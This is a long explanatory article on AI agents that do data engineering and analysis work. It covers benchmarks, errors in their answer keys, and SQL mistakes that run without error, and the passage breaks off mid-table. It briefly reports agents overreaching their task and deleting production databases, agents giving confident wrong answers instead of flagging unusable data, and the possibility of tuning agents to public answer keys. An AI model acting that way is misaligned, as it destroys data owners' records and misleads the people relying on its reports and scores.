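# AI agents in data engineering and data science: how they fail on production data and how the damage is limited

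## What do data agents do, and why is production data hard to work on safely?

A data agent is a language model that plans and carries out data work in several steps, using queries, code and other software tools. Someone might ask for last month's sales by region, or for a supplier's price list to be loaded every night. The agent finds the relevant tables, writes the code, runs it and acts on the results. Until recently, data engineers, analysts and data scientists did all of this by hand. Much of the work touches production data, which is the live data that people and systems rely on, as opposed to a test or staging copy. A mistake there can end up in a sales report, a stock order or a customer's bill.

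### From source systems to decisions

A company's data starts out in the systems that run the business, such as the web shop's order database, the payment provider, the customer-service software and many spreadsheets. These systems handle one transaction at a time and are poorly suited to answering questions that span several systems, so companies copy the data into a data warehouse, a central database used for analysis.

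The copying often follows a pattern called extract, load, transform (ELT). *ELT-Bench-Verified* (Zanoli, Giovannini and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents that build such systems, describes the typical set-up. A connector tool such as Airbyte extracts data from databases, web interfaces and flat files, and loads it, still raw, into a cloud warehouse such as Snowflake. Code in SQL, the standard language for querying databases, then transforms the raw tables into ones ready for analysis. This code is usually organised with a tool called dbt. A scheduled chain of these jobs is called a pipeline, and many pipelines run every night or every hour with nobody watching.

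The finished tables feed dashboards, forecasts and automated decisions, such as reordering stock when predicted sales pass a threshold. Data engineers build and repair the pipelines. Analysts write the queries and definitions behind the reports, and data scientists fit the statistical and predictive models. In small teams one person does all three jobs.

The Practical Data Community, a group around the data-engineering writer Joe Reis, asked 1,101 data professionals to name up to two activities that take most of their team's time. In its *2026 State of Data Engineering Survey* (2026), some 55% chose modelling and transformation, 48% ingestion and pipelines, 34% analytics, 26% "fighting fires" and 11% machine learning and AI. So most of the labour goes into code that sits between the source data and the dashboards, and that the people reading the dashboards never see.

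### One request, step by step

A small online shop, for example, has three orders worth 100, 50 and 200, for a total of 350. Its data warehouse has one table of orders, one of the items in each order, and one of customers. The shop has refunded the second order. The customer who placed the third order is missing from the customer table, which can happen when data from two systems loads at different times.

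| Order | Amount | Rows in the item table | Refunded? | Customer in the customer table? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 2 | No | Yes |
| 2 | 50 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 200 | 3 | No | No |

The orders table and the item table differ in grain, which is what one row stands for. The orders table has one row per order, three in all, and the item table has one row per item in an order, six in all. Anyone who combines the tables has to keep track of this difference.

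Suppose a manager asks a data agent for the shop's revenue. The agent starts by reading the schema, which lists the database's tables, their columns and the type of value in each column. The schema includes a numeric column for the order amount, but it does not show whether refunds have been subtracted.

The agent then turns the ordinary-language question into a SQL query, a task called text-to-SQL. Here the query might be a single line that adds up the amount column. The agent runs it on the warehouse and gets 350.

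The agent then reads the result and decides what to do next, which distinguishes it from a program that only translates questions into queries. If the query had named a column that does not exist, the database would have returned an error message, and the agent would have corrected the name and tried again. It might also try again after an empty result. It might inspect a few rows, find the refund, subtract 50 and arrive at 300. Or it might stop at 350, which looks like an ordinary number.

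The agent then answers the manager. If the manager wanted the figure every morning, the agent instead deploys a new table built from the query and a scheduled job that refreshes the table each night. Anyone who later doubts the figure will want to start with the trace, which is the stored record of the agent's tool calls, queries, results and final answer.

Building a whole pipeline follows the same loop with more steps. In tests by Zanoli and colleagues, the agent read the connection details from a configuration file, wrote and deployed the set-up for each data source and the warehouse, and started the loading jobs. It then ran a script that checked on the jobs until all had finished. After that, it wrote SQL transformations based on a specification of the required tables and ran them to create the tables in the warehouse. One pass over 100 such pipelines with Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic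 model since superseded, took two days and seven hours and cost $343 in model fees, or about $3.40 a pipeline.

Longer tasks also have more steps at which an error can occur. *AI Agents for Data Engineering* (Winks, 2026), a guide from the data-catalogue vendor Atlan, calculates that twenty steps that each succeed 99% of the time will all succeed about 82% of the time, or about 36% of the time if each step succeeds 95% of the time. This assumes that steps fail independently and that no later step repairs an earlier one. Agents do repair many mistakes, because they read error messages and try again, so the calculation probably overstates the risk from mistakes that produce an error message. Retrying is not much help with mistakes that produce a plausible number.

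### Who runs the code, and what it may touch

Vendors use the word "agent" for products with quite different risks. An assistant drafts a query for a person to run, and that person can read the code first and refuse to run it. This safeguard works only if people read the code, and they often do not. Reis (2026), in *AI Is Here, But The Hard Parts Haven't Changed*, admits that he has not read every line that AI tools write for him, and doubts that his readers have either.

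An agent with read access to live data runs its own queries and reports what it finds. It cannot damage a table, but it can give a wrong answer that nobody has vetted. It can also cause data exposure, meaning that data reaches a person or system not entitled to see it, for instance when a chat reply includes a salary column.

An agent that changes tables or schedules jobs unattended can do lasting harm. According to Winks, one such product, Google's BigQuery Data Engineering Agent, became generally available in April 2026. It writes and modifies pipelines from plain-language requests. The worry is overreach, in which an agent reads, changes or deletes data outside its assigned task. In the worst cases, agents have deleted whole production databases. The standard precaution is least privilege, which predates AI. An administrator gives an account only the permissions its task needs.

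Researchers have proposed a finer scale. *A Survey of Data Agents* (2025) and *Data Agents* (2026) both adapt the six levels of the SAE standard for driving automation:

- L0: people do everything.
- L1: the system answers single prompts and keeps no memory between them.
- L2: the agent uses tools and feedback to carry out set procedures.
- L3: the agent orchestrates a workflow, under conditions.
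- L4: the agent needs neither supervision nor explicit instructions.
- L5: the agent invents new methods of its own.

The scale is useful for sorting research systems, but it leaves out the most important variable for judging danger, which is what the agent's account has permission to do. The levels are based on who is in charge of the work. An L2 agent that can delete tables is more dangerous than an L3 agent that can only read them.

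### Why data work differs from other programming

In most programming, someone can write down beforehand what the code should produce. A sorting function should return a sorted list. But in data work, a manager who asks for revenue does not know the answer beforehand.

The right answer also depends on what the data means, which can't be worked out from the numbers alone. The shop's revenue is 350 if revenue means orders placed and 300 if it means money kept. If the manager wants revenue by customer, someone also has to decide what to do with the 200 from a customer who is not in the customer table. The people who can settle these questions often work in finance or sales and have never written the answers down.

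Companies have two main ways to keep figures consistent. One is to name a source of truth, the table an organisation has agreed to use for a given figure. The other is to maintain a semantic layer, a set of metric definitions from which software generates queries, so that "revenue" is calculated the same way each time. Both require someone to be responsible for the definition, and often nobody is. In dbt Labs' *2026 State of Analytics Engineering Report* (2026), 41% of respondents named unclear data ownership as a continuing problem, about the same as the year before.

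Reis argues that AI models have learned the textbook rules of data modelling but not what data means inside a particular organisation. Of the 194 data professionals in his March 2026 survey, 49% expected data modelling and semantic layers to matter most in 2027. He published that result in a newsletter sponsored by a company that sells data-modelling software, but his argument does not depend on the survey.

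A query based on a misunderstanding of the data can still run without an error and return a plausible but wrong result, which is called a silent error. Ordinary software has silent errors too, but in data work they are close to the norm. In data science, one form is target leakage, where a model's training data contains information that will not be available when the model is used. If the shop trained a model to predict refunds and included the refund date as an input, the model would perform very well in testing but be useless in practice.

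People used to catch some of this informally. The DQ Channels guest column *Why Data Quality Matters More in the Age of AI* describes how an analyst would check a figure that looked off before passing it on, and how a manager who knew that finance and sales define revenue differently would pick the right definition for the audience. An agent has only what the company has documented, and tends to fill gaps with assumptions. The column's author is a vendor selling a remedy, but the description of what analysts do will be familiar to people who have worked with them.

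Other people's work then depends on the result. Once the shop's revenue table exists, a dashboard reads from it, a forecasting model trains on it, and a bonus scheme may use it to calculate payments. Lineage, the record of which tables and reports draw on which others, shows what a mistake could affect, if it is kept up to date.

The mistake is also harder to undo than one in software. A developer can restore yesterday's code in a minute, but a team can recover overwritten rows only if a copy exists, and it can't recall a stock order already sent to the supplier.

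### How many companies use them

Almost every adoption figure comes from a company that sells to data teams, and the surveys measure different things. Their results are closest on the use of AI assistants. In the Practical Data Community survey, which the community says had no vendor sponsor, 82% of respondents use AI tools at least daily. The community recruited them through its newsletter and LinkedIn, which probably favours enthusiasts. In Snowflake's study of 150 German data and IT professionals, as summarised in ap Verlag's *85 Prozent nutzen KI täglich*, 85% use AI daily and 47% use it to prepare and transform data.

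dbt Labs, which makes dbt, surveyed 363 people between December 2025 and February 2026 for the 2026 edition of its *State of Analytics Engineering Report*, and 72% said they prioritise AI-assisted coding. That figure is often cited as the share of data teams that use AI to write code. The previous edition, *The 2025 State of Analytics Engineering Report* (2025), is a better source for actual use, and it found that 70% already used AI to help develop code. Neither figure measures the use of agents. The most telling result in the 2026 edition may be that only 24% prioritise AI for managing pipelines, which includes testing and quality controls, while 71% worry about wrong or invented data reaching the people who rely on it.

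Individuals have adopted AI well ahead of organisations. Only 9.9% of the Practical Data Community's respondents said their organisation has AI embedded in most workflows.

The closest figures for agents specifically come from The Modern Data Company, a data-platform vendor that surveyed more than 540 data leaders and practitioners in 66 countries. *AI agents outpace trust in enterprise data, survey finds* (Tarre, 2026) reports interim results in which 23.5% run agents in production in their data and analytics workflows and another 33.8% are piloting them. Only 8.4% consider the data that feeds their AI trustworthy enough for production. In a Snowflake survey cited in ITPro's *Data engineers have never been more important*, 20% were already deploying agents in their workflows. Two vendor surveys do not prove much, but a reasonable guess is that the share using agents is between a fifth and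 a quarter.

According to Databricks' *State of AI Agents* (2026), agents create 80% of the databases on Neon, a database service that Databricks owns, up from 0.1% two years earlier. The report also says that agents create 97% of Neon's branches, which are isolated working copies for testing. These counts come from the service's own logs, and Databricks links the growth to people building apps by describing them to an AI. Each database counts equally, so a thousand throwaway databases behind prototype apps add more to the total than one bank's warehouse.

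AI enthusiasts, at least, are quickly giving agents permission to write data. For *The 2026 AI Engineering Report* (2026), the investor Amplify Partners and the software companies Notion and Vercel surveyed more than 1,000 engineers who build AI products. Among teams using agents, 89% said their agents can write data, up from 52% a year earlier, though most still keep a person in the loop. "Write data" could cover anything from a note in an app to a warehouse table, and these engineers are not data teams.

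Fewer companies let agents act without human involvement. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports on VentureBeat's August survey of 140 self-selected readers and panel members. Of these respondents, 27% let some low-risk agents put changes into production without human validation, 20% are building towards it and 35% rule it out for the foreseeable future. The questions covered all kinds of code and system changes, so the answers only roughly indicate how many companies would let an agent alter a warehouse table unattended.

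## How often do agents get data work right?

The best published scores for data agents range from about a third of the work done correctly to about nine-tenths, depending on the benchmark. A benchmark is a set of tasks with an answer key and a script that compares an agent's results with the key. Much of the range comes from differences in difficulty. But the answer keys also contain far more mistakes than people who quote the scores tend to realise, and correcting them can change which agent ranks first.

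### Writing a single query

Text-to-SQL has been tested the longest. Usually, a script runs the agent's query and a reference query written by a person, and counts the agent's answer as right if the results match.

XLANG Lab's *Spider 2.0* is the harder successor to Spider, a benchmark from 2018. Its 632 original tasks come from real company uses. The databases often have more than 1,000 columns, and a correct query can exceed 100 lines. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, solved 86.6% of the tasks in the first Spider but only 10.1% of those in Spider 2.0.

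Scores have risen fast since then. Technology companies now compete on Spider 2.0-Snow, a version that has 547 questions about databases held in Snowflake and supplies well-prepared documentation for them. On 31 May 2026, the top entry on its leaderboard, Native mini, scored 90.31. A joint entry from AT&T and RelationalAI followed with 86.28, and one from ByteDance with 84.10.

Better models explain only part of the rise. Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, scores 25.78 in the basic agent that the benchmark's makers supply and 61.43 in an agent built by the Chinese company Meituan. The difference comes from the software around the model, which developers call a harness. The harness determines which tools the model can use, how it sees the schema, and what happens when a query fails, so a company may get very different results from the same model in a different harness.

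The top scores may also overstate the agents' ability because the answers are public. XLANG Lab released them in December 2024 so that teams could score their own agents. A team can use them to adjust its agent until the score rises, without improving it on other databases. There is no evidence that the leading teams did this, but a score on hidden questions would be more reliable.

Success on one benchmark is a poor guide to success on another. *Agentic-SQL Revisited* (Su, Peng and colleagues, 2026) collects published results in which the DIN-SQL method, running on GPT-4, scored 85.3% on the original Spider benchmark and 55.9% on BIRD, which has larger and messier databases. The same method with GPT-4o scores zero on the Spider 2.0-Snow leaderboard.

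### When the answer key is wrong

BIRD and Spider 2.0 both depend on correct reference queries written by people. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin and Zhu (2026) checked these queries for BIRD Mini-Dev, an official subset with 498 distinct questions, and for the 121 Spider 2.0-Snow questions whose reference queries are public.

An AI agent first tested each reference query against the database and wrote a report. Two members of the team then independently judged every example the agent had flagged, and all four members discussed any disagreements. The team overruled about one in six of the agent's flags on BIRD. They also looked for the same kinds of mistake elsewhere in the same databases. In total, they found errors in 263 of the BIRD examples (52.8%) and 76 of the Spider examples (62.8%).

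The most common problem, present in about 58% of the faulty examples in each set, was that the annotator had misunderstood the data. In one BIRD database an event can have several rows in the budget table, and the reference queries did not add them up. Other reference queries did not do what the question asked, such as one that swapped longitude and latitude. Some relied on false background knowledge, for instance that grades 1 to 12 include kindergarten. Some questions had no single answer, such as one about a doctor's diagnosis in a database where two tables have a diagnosis column. Agents make mistakes like these too, but the human annotators they are measured against did no better on many of these questions.

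An error in the key does not always change the verdict on an agent. To measure the effect, Jin and Zhu drew 100 random questions from BIRD's development set of 1,534, corrected the 48 that had problems, and ran 16 open-source agents on both versions. On average, 16.4 answers per agent went from wrong to right, and 8 went from right to wrong. The ranking changed a great deal, as these six agents show:

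| Agent | Rank before correction | Rank after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual-SQL | 1 | 7 |
| OpenSearch-SQL | 2 | 11 |
| GSR | 4 | 13 |
| GenaSQL | 6 | 1 (tied) |
| CHESS | 7 | 1 (tied) |
| MAC-SQL | 14 | 5 |

The correlation between the two rankings was 0.32, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. With only 16 agents, a correlation that weak could easily be due to chance. Before correction, the agents' ranking on the sample was close to their ranking on the full development set (a correlation of 0.85), so the sample itself was not unusual.

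The new ranking is uncertain too. With 100 questions, a score of 81% has a margin of error of about 8 points in each direction. The team also rewrote 19 of the questions, partly to remove ambiguity, so some of the improvement probably came from clearer wording, which a manager's unedited question in a chat window may lack.

Errors in the answer key can make an agent look worse than it is, because the script marks correct answers wrong. CHESS's score rose from 62% to 81% largely because its correct answers were no longer marked wrong. In several cases the annotators had forgotten to remove duplicates before counting, but CHESS had removed them.

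An incorrect answer key can also inflate an agent's score, if the agent makes the same mistake as the annotator. The model SFT CodeS-15B fell from 56% to 52% after the key was corrected, and two of the passes it lost were on questions where both it and the annotators had failed to remove duplicates. A wrong query can also pass because it happens to return the right result on the test data. One BIRD question asks for the slowest driver on a certain lap, and the lap times are stored as text. Sorted as text, 11 minutes comes before 2 minutes, so a query that sorts the column directly is wrong. The original data didn't expose this error, so the auditors had to add an invented driver with an 11-minute lap before the script could detect it.

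A made-up example shows how the two effects can reverse a ranking. Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions and the answer key is wrong on 40 of them. Agent A correctly answers 54 of the 60 questions with a correct key and 36 of the other 40. Its true score is 90, but the scoring script gives it 54. Agent B correctly answers 42 of the 60 and 12 of the 40, so its true score is 54. It also repeats the annotators' mistake on another 20 of the 40, so the script gives it 62 and ranks it above A.

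The 62.8% error rate should not be held against the current Spider leaderboard, though, because Jin and Zhu audited the reference queries as they stood on 20 August 2025, and the Spider team updated them on 29 October. The benchmark's website also describes a repair to the scoring software and refreshed scores in an entry dated 29 October 2024, where the year is apparently a slip. It is unclear how many errors remain.

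A score of 90 suggests that the update removed many of the errors, that the leading teams have learned the answer key's quirks, or both. For seven of the audited Spider questions, for example, an answer counted as correct only if the agent had stripped out quotation marks, a requirement the questions did not mention. An agent tuned on the public answers could learn to do that, but the habit would be useless outside the benchmark.

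### Building a whole pipeline

Writing one query is a small part of data engineering. *ELT-Bench* (Jin, Zhu and Kang, 2025) tests agents on building 100 complete pipelines, following the steps described earlier. The pipelines use 835 source tables and produce 203 finished tables in total.

The benchmark scores loading and transformation separately. Loading succeeds if every source table arrives with the right number of rows, which is a lenient check because a table with garbled values would still pass. A finished table is correct only if every required column matches the answer key. This check is strict, since finished tables have about twelve columns on average and a single wrong column fails the table.

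Counting rows did at least catch one typical mistake. Some agents ran the same loading job several times, so a source with 100 rows became a table with 300, and any total from that table would be three times too high. One of the early agents did this in 12 of the 100 tasks.

In the first tests, the best agent loaded 57% of the pipelines correctly and built 3.9% of the finished tables. SWE-Agent, a general coding agent, scored 37% and 1% running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Zanoli and colleagues later repeated the test with SWE-Agent, changing only the model to Claude Sonnet 4.5. They then corrected the benchmark and scored the agent again.

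| Model and benchmark version | Pipelines loaded | Finished tables correct |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, original | 37% | 1% (2 of 203) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, original | 96% | 22.66% (46 of 203) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, corrected | 96% | 32.51% (66 of 203) |

The newer model accounts for 44 additional tables, and the corrections account for 20. Loading is close to solved, at least for the sources and tools in this benchmark, but transformation still fails about two times in three.

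The corrections came from an audit of 81 pipelines in which the agent had built its tables but at least one column did not match the answer key. For each of the 660 mismatched columns, an AI agent searched for a query that would reproduce the key's values, and a data engineer reviewed every report. The team attributed 442 of the mismatches (67%) to the agent, mostly because of faulty query logic or the wrong kind of join between tables, and the other 218 (33%) to errors in the benchmark.

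In most of those 218 cases the agent's answer was fine and the script was too rigid. One task asked for a country's growth rate. The agent gave 0.0441 and the key had 4.41, the same rate as a percentage, so the script marked the whole column wrong. In other cases the answer key made no sense. One column was supposed to mark posts by "the most influential user", but the key could be reproduced only by marking posts by users with a reputation score of exactly 995, who ranked 306th.

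Zanoli and colleagues emphasise that 82.7% of the 81 failed pipelines contained at least one benchmark error, but by the same counts, 85% contained at least one agent error. Most had both, so correcting the benchmark changed only 20 tables from fail to pass.

No sensible query could reproduce the answer key for 30 of the columns. Three data engineers, working separately with full access to the source data, wrote their own queries for these columns. On average, any two of them agreed only 58% of the time, and on six columns all three got different results. The team gave up on finding a right answer and removed the columns. These were the benchmark's worst cases, but its makers had already checked by hand every question they borrowed from BIRD.

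The corrected score is still not exact. The audit checked only columns that the script had marked wrong, so its corrections could only raise the score, and it could not find columns where the agent and the key shared a mistake. But reviewers also checked 15 of the columns that still failed under the new script and thought 7 of the agent's answers were acceptable, so the new script may still be too harsh.

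A second agent, with a simpler harness and the same model, also finished with 66 correct tables after the corrections, although not the same 66. Both agents scored much higher by column, matching roughly 75% and 80% of the columns. The usefulness of such output depends on whether anyone can tell which columns are wrong.

No published run of the full benchmark appears to use a model later than Claude Sonnet 4.5, so 32.51% is probably out of date. *kRAIG* (2026), which describes an agent specialised in building pipelines, reports 75% for loading and 25% for transformation. All the percentages in its comparison with rival agents are multiples of 12.5, which suggests a sample of perhaps eight pipelines. The rival agents also ran on older Claude models. ELT-Bench covers only one combination of tools, as *DataClawEval* (2026) points out. That newer benchmark has 100 tasks for five data-processing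 systems.

### Messier questions and longer analyses

In the benchmarks so far, someone has already put the data in one place or described exactly which tables to build. Ma, Shankar and colleagues (2026) wanted something closer to an ordinary business question, so for *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* they first interviewed six companies that were building data agents. The companies' data was spread across several database systems, the same customer or product had differently formatted identifiers in each, and some facts had to be extracted from free text. Many questions also needed specialist knowledge.

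The resulting Data Agent Benchmark has 104 questions on 17 datasets across four database systems. Because company data is confidential, the team deliberately damaged public datasets instead. In one, a contract worth 1.5 million dollars might appear as "1500000", as "1.5M" or written out in words. In another, a book's number has the prefix "bid" in one database and "bref" in the other, and the agent has to work out that both refer to the same book.

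Each agent tried every question five times. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was right 57% of the time, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 52% and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 48%. GPT-5.5 gave at least one right answer in five attempts on 70% of the questions, but that is little help to someone who asks only once, or who gets different answers and can't tell which is right.

Accuracy varied widely between datasets. GPT-5.5 was right every time on questions about stock indexes, 18% of the time on software vulnerabilities, and never on patents. No other agent solved a patent question either. The patent dates appear in many forms, such as "March the 18th, 2019", and the agents tried to extract them with fixed text patterns that missed some forms.

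Agents' wrong answers rarely came from using the wrong data. An AI judge that classified the failures attributed 11% to wrong data, 31% to a bad plan and 57% to bad execution. In one case, an agent searched for the word "male" and also matched "female". The exact shares are doubtful, because a human reviewer fully agreed with the judge on only 20 of 30 cases and a second AI judge split the blame almost evenly between planning and execution. But both judges found that wrong data was a much smaller problem than the other two.

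The team also tested whether documentation helps. Hints about how the data was damaged raised Gemini's score by 4 points and lowered the other two agents' scores very slightly. Some hints led agents to doubt an answer that was already correct. Removing the database descriptions as well as the hints lowered scores by at most 5 points compared with the full information. That effect is surprisingly small, but these are public datasets whose table and column names often make their meaning clear.

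The scoring script checks only whether the correct answer appears somewhere in the response, so an agent that lists every correct book and adds three incorrect ones still passes. A score can therefore be too high even when the answer key has no errors. Scores from different dates may also not be comparable, because in March 2026 the version on EPIC Data Lab's leaderboard had only 54 questions and 12 datasets.

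Data science tasks take longer and may involve fitting a model or drawing a chart. *AgenticDataBench* (Sun, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) contains 344 of them from 15 fields. The Chinese financial technology company Ant Group, where many of the authors work, supplied 102 tasks from its own business. The team used AI to help generate the other 242 from public datasets, and experts revised them. The reference solutions average 114 lines of code.

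The best of twelve combinations of model and harness, Kimi-K2.5 in OpenAI's Codex, scored 48.8 out of 100. This score is not the percentage of tasks solved, because some types of task give partial credit. For example, a predictive model earns more points the smaller its errors are. The harness again affected the results. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 46.6 in Anthropic's own Claude Code but 31.6 in Codex, where it often stopped before producing a solution.

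Scores varied even more by field. No combination got above 25 on real estate, where the agent has to align data from several sources, but the best reached 74 on monitoring loan risk. Analysis steps such as validating data and calculating statistics caused the largest share of failures. When the team raised the time and step limits and reran some of the tasks that had hit them, the scores hardly improved. *DAComp* (Lei, Meng and colleagues, 2026) combines analysis with data engineering in a set of 210 tasks.

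### What a company can learn from a score

A benchmark is most useful for identifying what agents can't do. If no agent can extract dates from patent text, a company with free-text contracts in its data warehouse should not assume that its agent can extract dates from them. The results also give a rough idea of where to focus supervision, since loading data from common sources needs less of it than the transformations that follow.

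An agent's benchmark score does not predict how often it will be right at a particular company. An agent that scores 57% on the Data Agent Benchmark might be right 95% of the time at a company that mostly asks for simple totals from one tidy table, or 20% of the time at one with messy customer records. GPT-5.5's results ranged from 0 to 100% within a single benchmark. Small differences between agents' scores are even less informative, given what happened to the BIRD ranking.

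On most of these benchmarks, an agent that says it cannot answer also gets the same zero as one that confidently gives a wrong number, although the wrong number is far more dangerous. In the Data Agent Benchmark, agents refused to try in only about 1% of the runs that finished without a correct answer. In nearly all the rest, a user would have received something that looked like an answer. The benchmark's questions only require reading data, so a good score is no evidence that an agent can safely change or delete it. Ma and colleagues warn that accuracy on their benchmark does not show that an agent is ready for use, particularly in regulated fields.

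*Evals for Data Agents*, a guide to testing such systems, notes that a general benchmark and a product's own tests measure different things. It still recommends reading the benchmark's failure analysis, which found, for example, that agents often stuck to their first plan after the data had contradicted it.

A company can instead test agents on its own past work. Tencent did this for *SiriusDeliver* (2026), a system that automates data warehouse jobs. It collected 200 real requests from the first half of 2026, removed exact duplicates, and made sure that the system had not learned from any of the test cases. Tencent cannot publish the test because it would reveal the company's schemas. Outsiders therefore cannot check the results, but the answers also stay out of future models' training data.

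A private test does not have to be huge, but 50 cases are too few to choose between most competing products. If an agent gets 70% of 50 cases right, the margin of error is about 13 points in each direction. With 200 cases, it falls to about 6 points.

The company's own answer key will have errors too. Professional annotators made errors in about half of BIRD Mini-Dev, and an analyst writing test answers between other jobs is unlikely to do much better. Two people should write the answers separately and compare them. Where they disagree, the company may have found a figure it has never properly defined. Checking some of the answers marked correct also helps, because a review of only the failures will miss any mistake that the agent and the analyst both made.

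## How can a query run without error and still give the wrong answer?

A database checks whether it can run a query, but not whether the query matches what the user wanted to find out. *TAHOE* (2026), which describes a text-to-SQL system that learns from its past mistakes, separates syntax errors from semantic errors. The database rejects a query with a syntax error, such as a function name it does not recognise. A query with a semantic error runs but returns the wrong data, and finding the mistake requires either a known correct answer or a person who checks. In one example, the user wants to include ties, but the query ends in `LIMIT 1` and returns only one row.

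Human analysts make semantic errors too, and made the same kinds before AI. The small shop with three orders, worth 350 in total or 300 without the refunded one, can illustrate most of these mistakes.

### Joins that multiply or drop rows

A join combines two tables by matching their rows on a shared column. Suppose the manager wants to see revenue by product category. The categories are in the item table, so the agent joins the orders to their items and adds up the order amounts, starting with the overall total:

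```sql
SELECT SUM(orders.amount)
FROM orders
JOIN items ON items.order_id = orders.order_id;
```

The result is 850 instead of 350. The join produces one row for every matching pair, so an order with three items appears three times, each time with its full amount.

| Order | Amount | Rows after the join | Added to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 2 | 200 |
| 2 | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| 3 | 200 | 3 | 600 |
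| Total | 350 | 6 | 850 |

Data engineers call this fan-out. A manager who knows the shop would probably question a total of 850. But the same join also raises the average order value from about 117 to about 142, and an average of 142 looks normal.

A quick repair such as `SUM(DISTINCT orders.amount)` can also be wrong, because it counts each distinct amount only once. It returns 350 here only because no two orders have the same amount. If the shop received another order worth 100, the query would still return 350. A correct query adds up the item prices instead, or first reduces the item table to one row per order.

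Fan-out can also stay hidden until the data changes. *SpotIt* (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, 2025) discusses a question from the BIRD benchmark about how many male patients meet certain conditions. The reference query joins patients to their examinations and counts the resulting rows, while an AI-written query counts each patient once. Both return 2 on the benchmark's database, but their results will differ once a patient has two matching examinations.

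Joins can lose rows too. The standard join in SQL, called an inner join, keeps only the rows that have a match in both tables. If the manager asks for revenue by customer, the agent may write:

```sql
SELECT SUM(orders.amount)
FROM orders
JOIN customers ON customers.customer_id = orders.customer_id;
```

This query returns 150 because the customer who placed the third order is missing from the customer table, so the inner join drops that order, which is worth 200. A left join would keep all three orders and leave the customer details blank for the third. A later filter on one of the blank columns can still remove that order.

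A query that joins the orders to both tables returns 250. That is closer to the right answer than either 850 or 150, because the two mistakes partly cancel out.

### Missing values, dates and filters

SQL marks a missing value as NULL. Comparing anything with NULL gives "unknown" rather than true or false, and a filter keeps only the rows for which its condition is true. Suppose the shop's refund column contains "no" for order 1, "yes" for order 2 and NULL for order 3. An agent that wants to leave out refunds might write `WHERE refunded <> 'yes'` (`<>` means "is not equal to"). The total should be 300, but the query returns 100 because the comparison for order 3 gives "unknown" and the filter drops that order.

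SQL's `AVG` function skips missing values, so if the delivery costs of the three orders are 10, NULL and 20, it returns 15. That is right if the second cost is unknown, but if NULL means free delivery, the correct average is 10. Averaging averages can also give the wrong answer. In one failed run from the Data Agent Benchmark, described by Ma and colleagues, an agent had to find the average rating of books by decade. It averaged each book's ratings first and then averaged the results, so a book with two reviews counted as much as one with two thousand.

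Models rarely stop when the data cannot support an answer. *TrustDABench* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) starts with answerable questions about spreadsheets and similar files, then damages the data until no reliable answer is possible, for example by removing a column, replacing necessary values with nulls, or adding a conflicting value for the same fact. A model scored 1 if it refused or asked for clarification for the right reason, 0.5 if it noticed the problem but answered anyway, and 0 otherwise. The best of eight models, GPT-5.5, averaged 24%, and on about two thirds of the questions it gave no valid refusal or warning.

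The eight models averaged 16.49% when information was missing and 0.46% when it conflicted. An AI judge assigned these scores, and every question in this part of the test was unanswerable, so a model that refused everything could have done very well. But the judge alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap. An agent can easily notice a missing column, but it will find a conflict only if it compares rows it has no particular reason to compare.

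Shi and colleagues also tested changes to the data that did not affect the correct answer. The most damaging for every model was adding rows explicitly marked as not being real observations. For the shop, the equivalent would be a labelled test order in the same table as the real orders, which an agent would include if it added up the whole column.

Dates cause trouble even when every value is present. For September's revenue, an agent might write:

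```sql
WHERE ordered_at BETWEEN '2026-09-01' AND '2026-09-30'
```

If the column also records the time of day, the end date means midnight at the start of 30 September, and the query misses nearly all of that day. If the shop's third order came in at six that evening, September's revenue comes out as 150. The inner join gave the same wrong figure for a different reason, so the cause can't be identified from the figure alone. The safer filter selects times from 1 September up to, but not including, 1 October.

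Many systems store times in UTC, the international reference time. An order placed in Berlin at 00:30 on 1 October has a UTC time of 22:30 on 30 September. If a German shop's report groups orders by UTC date, it counts this order in September instead of October. The yearly total hardly changes, but the monthly figures no longer match those from the finance department.

A filter can also specify a value that does not occur in the data. If the shop's status column says "refunded" and the agent searches for "Refunded", a count of refunds returns 0 in many databases. *SafeQL* (2026) notes that an impossible filter causes no runtime error. Many text-to-SQL benchmarks treat an empty result as an error, although it is sometimes the right answer. A careful agent can notice the zero and investigate. The same mistake is harder to spot in an exclusion, because `WHERE status <> 'Refunded'` leaves the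 refunds in and revenue comes out as a plausible 350.

*UniQL* (2026) compares text-to-SQL across the SQL dialects of different database systems. In most dialects, the failures were mainly wrong filter values and wrong references to tables or columns, which suggests that models often get the overall structure of a query right but make mistakes in the details.

### Why the agent gets no signal

An agent can correct a misspelled column name because the database returns an error message, but the query that returns 850 produces no error. The database finds the tables, matches the columns and returns one number of the expected type, so the task appears finished to the agent. The agent could easily run checks that would reveal the mistake, such as counting the rows before and after the join or comparing the total with a simple sum of the orders table, but nothing in the result gives it a reason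 to do so.

Some databases suppress errors that a stricter system would report. Klopfenstein and colleagues found a BIRD reference query that was supposed to exclude two laboratory codes, "-" and "+-", but the annotator had written `rnp != '-' OR '+-'`. SQLite, the database system used there, treats the text "+-" on its own as false, so the query excluded only "-". It still returned a plausible date of birth, the same one as a correctly written query.

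In a small experiment reported in *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, write 300 queries for BIRD questions. Of these, 51 did not run and 249 did, but only 66 returned the same result as the reference query. By that standard, the other 183 gave wrong answers without an error message. Some of the 183 were probably right, because BIRD's answer key contains errors, and stronger systems score far higher on BIRD. But for this model at least, fixing every query that raised an error would have left most of the failures in place.

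### Stale, contradictory and truncated input

A correct query gives a wrong answer if the data is out of date. When the shop's nightly loading job fails, the revenue table still contains the previous day's rows, and the agent's query runs as usual.

*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) presents a tool for testing how agents handle such faults. The tool records an agent's run with working tools, then repeats the run with one tool response changed. The earlier responses stay the same, so a difference in behaviour can be traced to the fault. The test suite has 120 scenarios, ten for each of twelve types of fault. In the four types that concern data quality, the agent passes if it points out the problem instead of relying on the response.

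| Agent | Stale | Contradictory | Irrelevant | Empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
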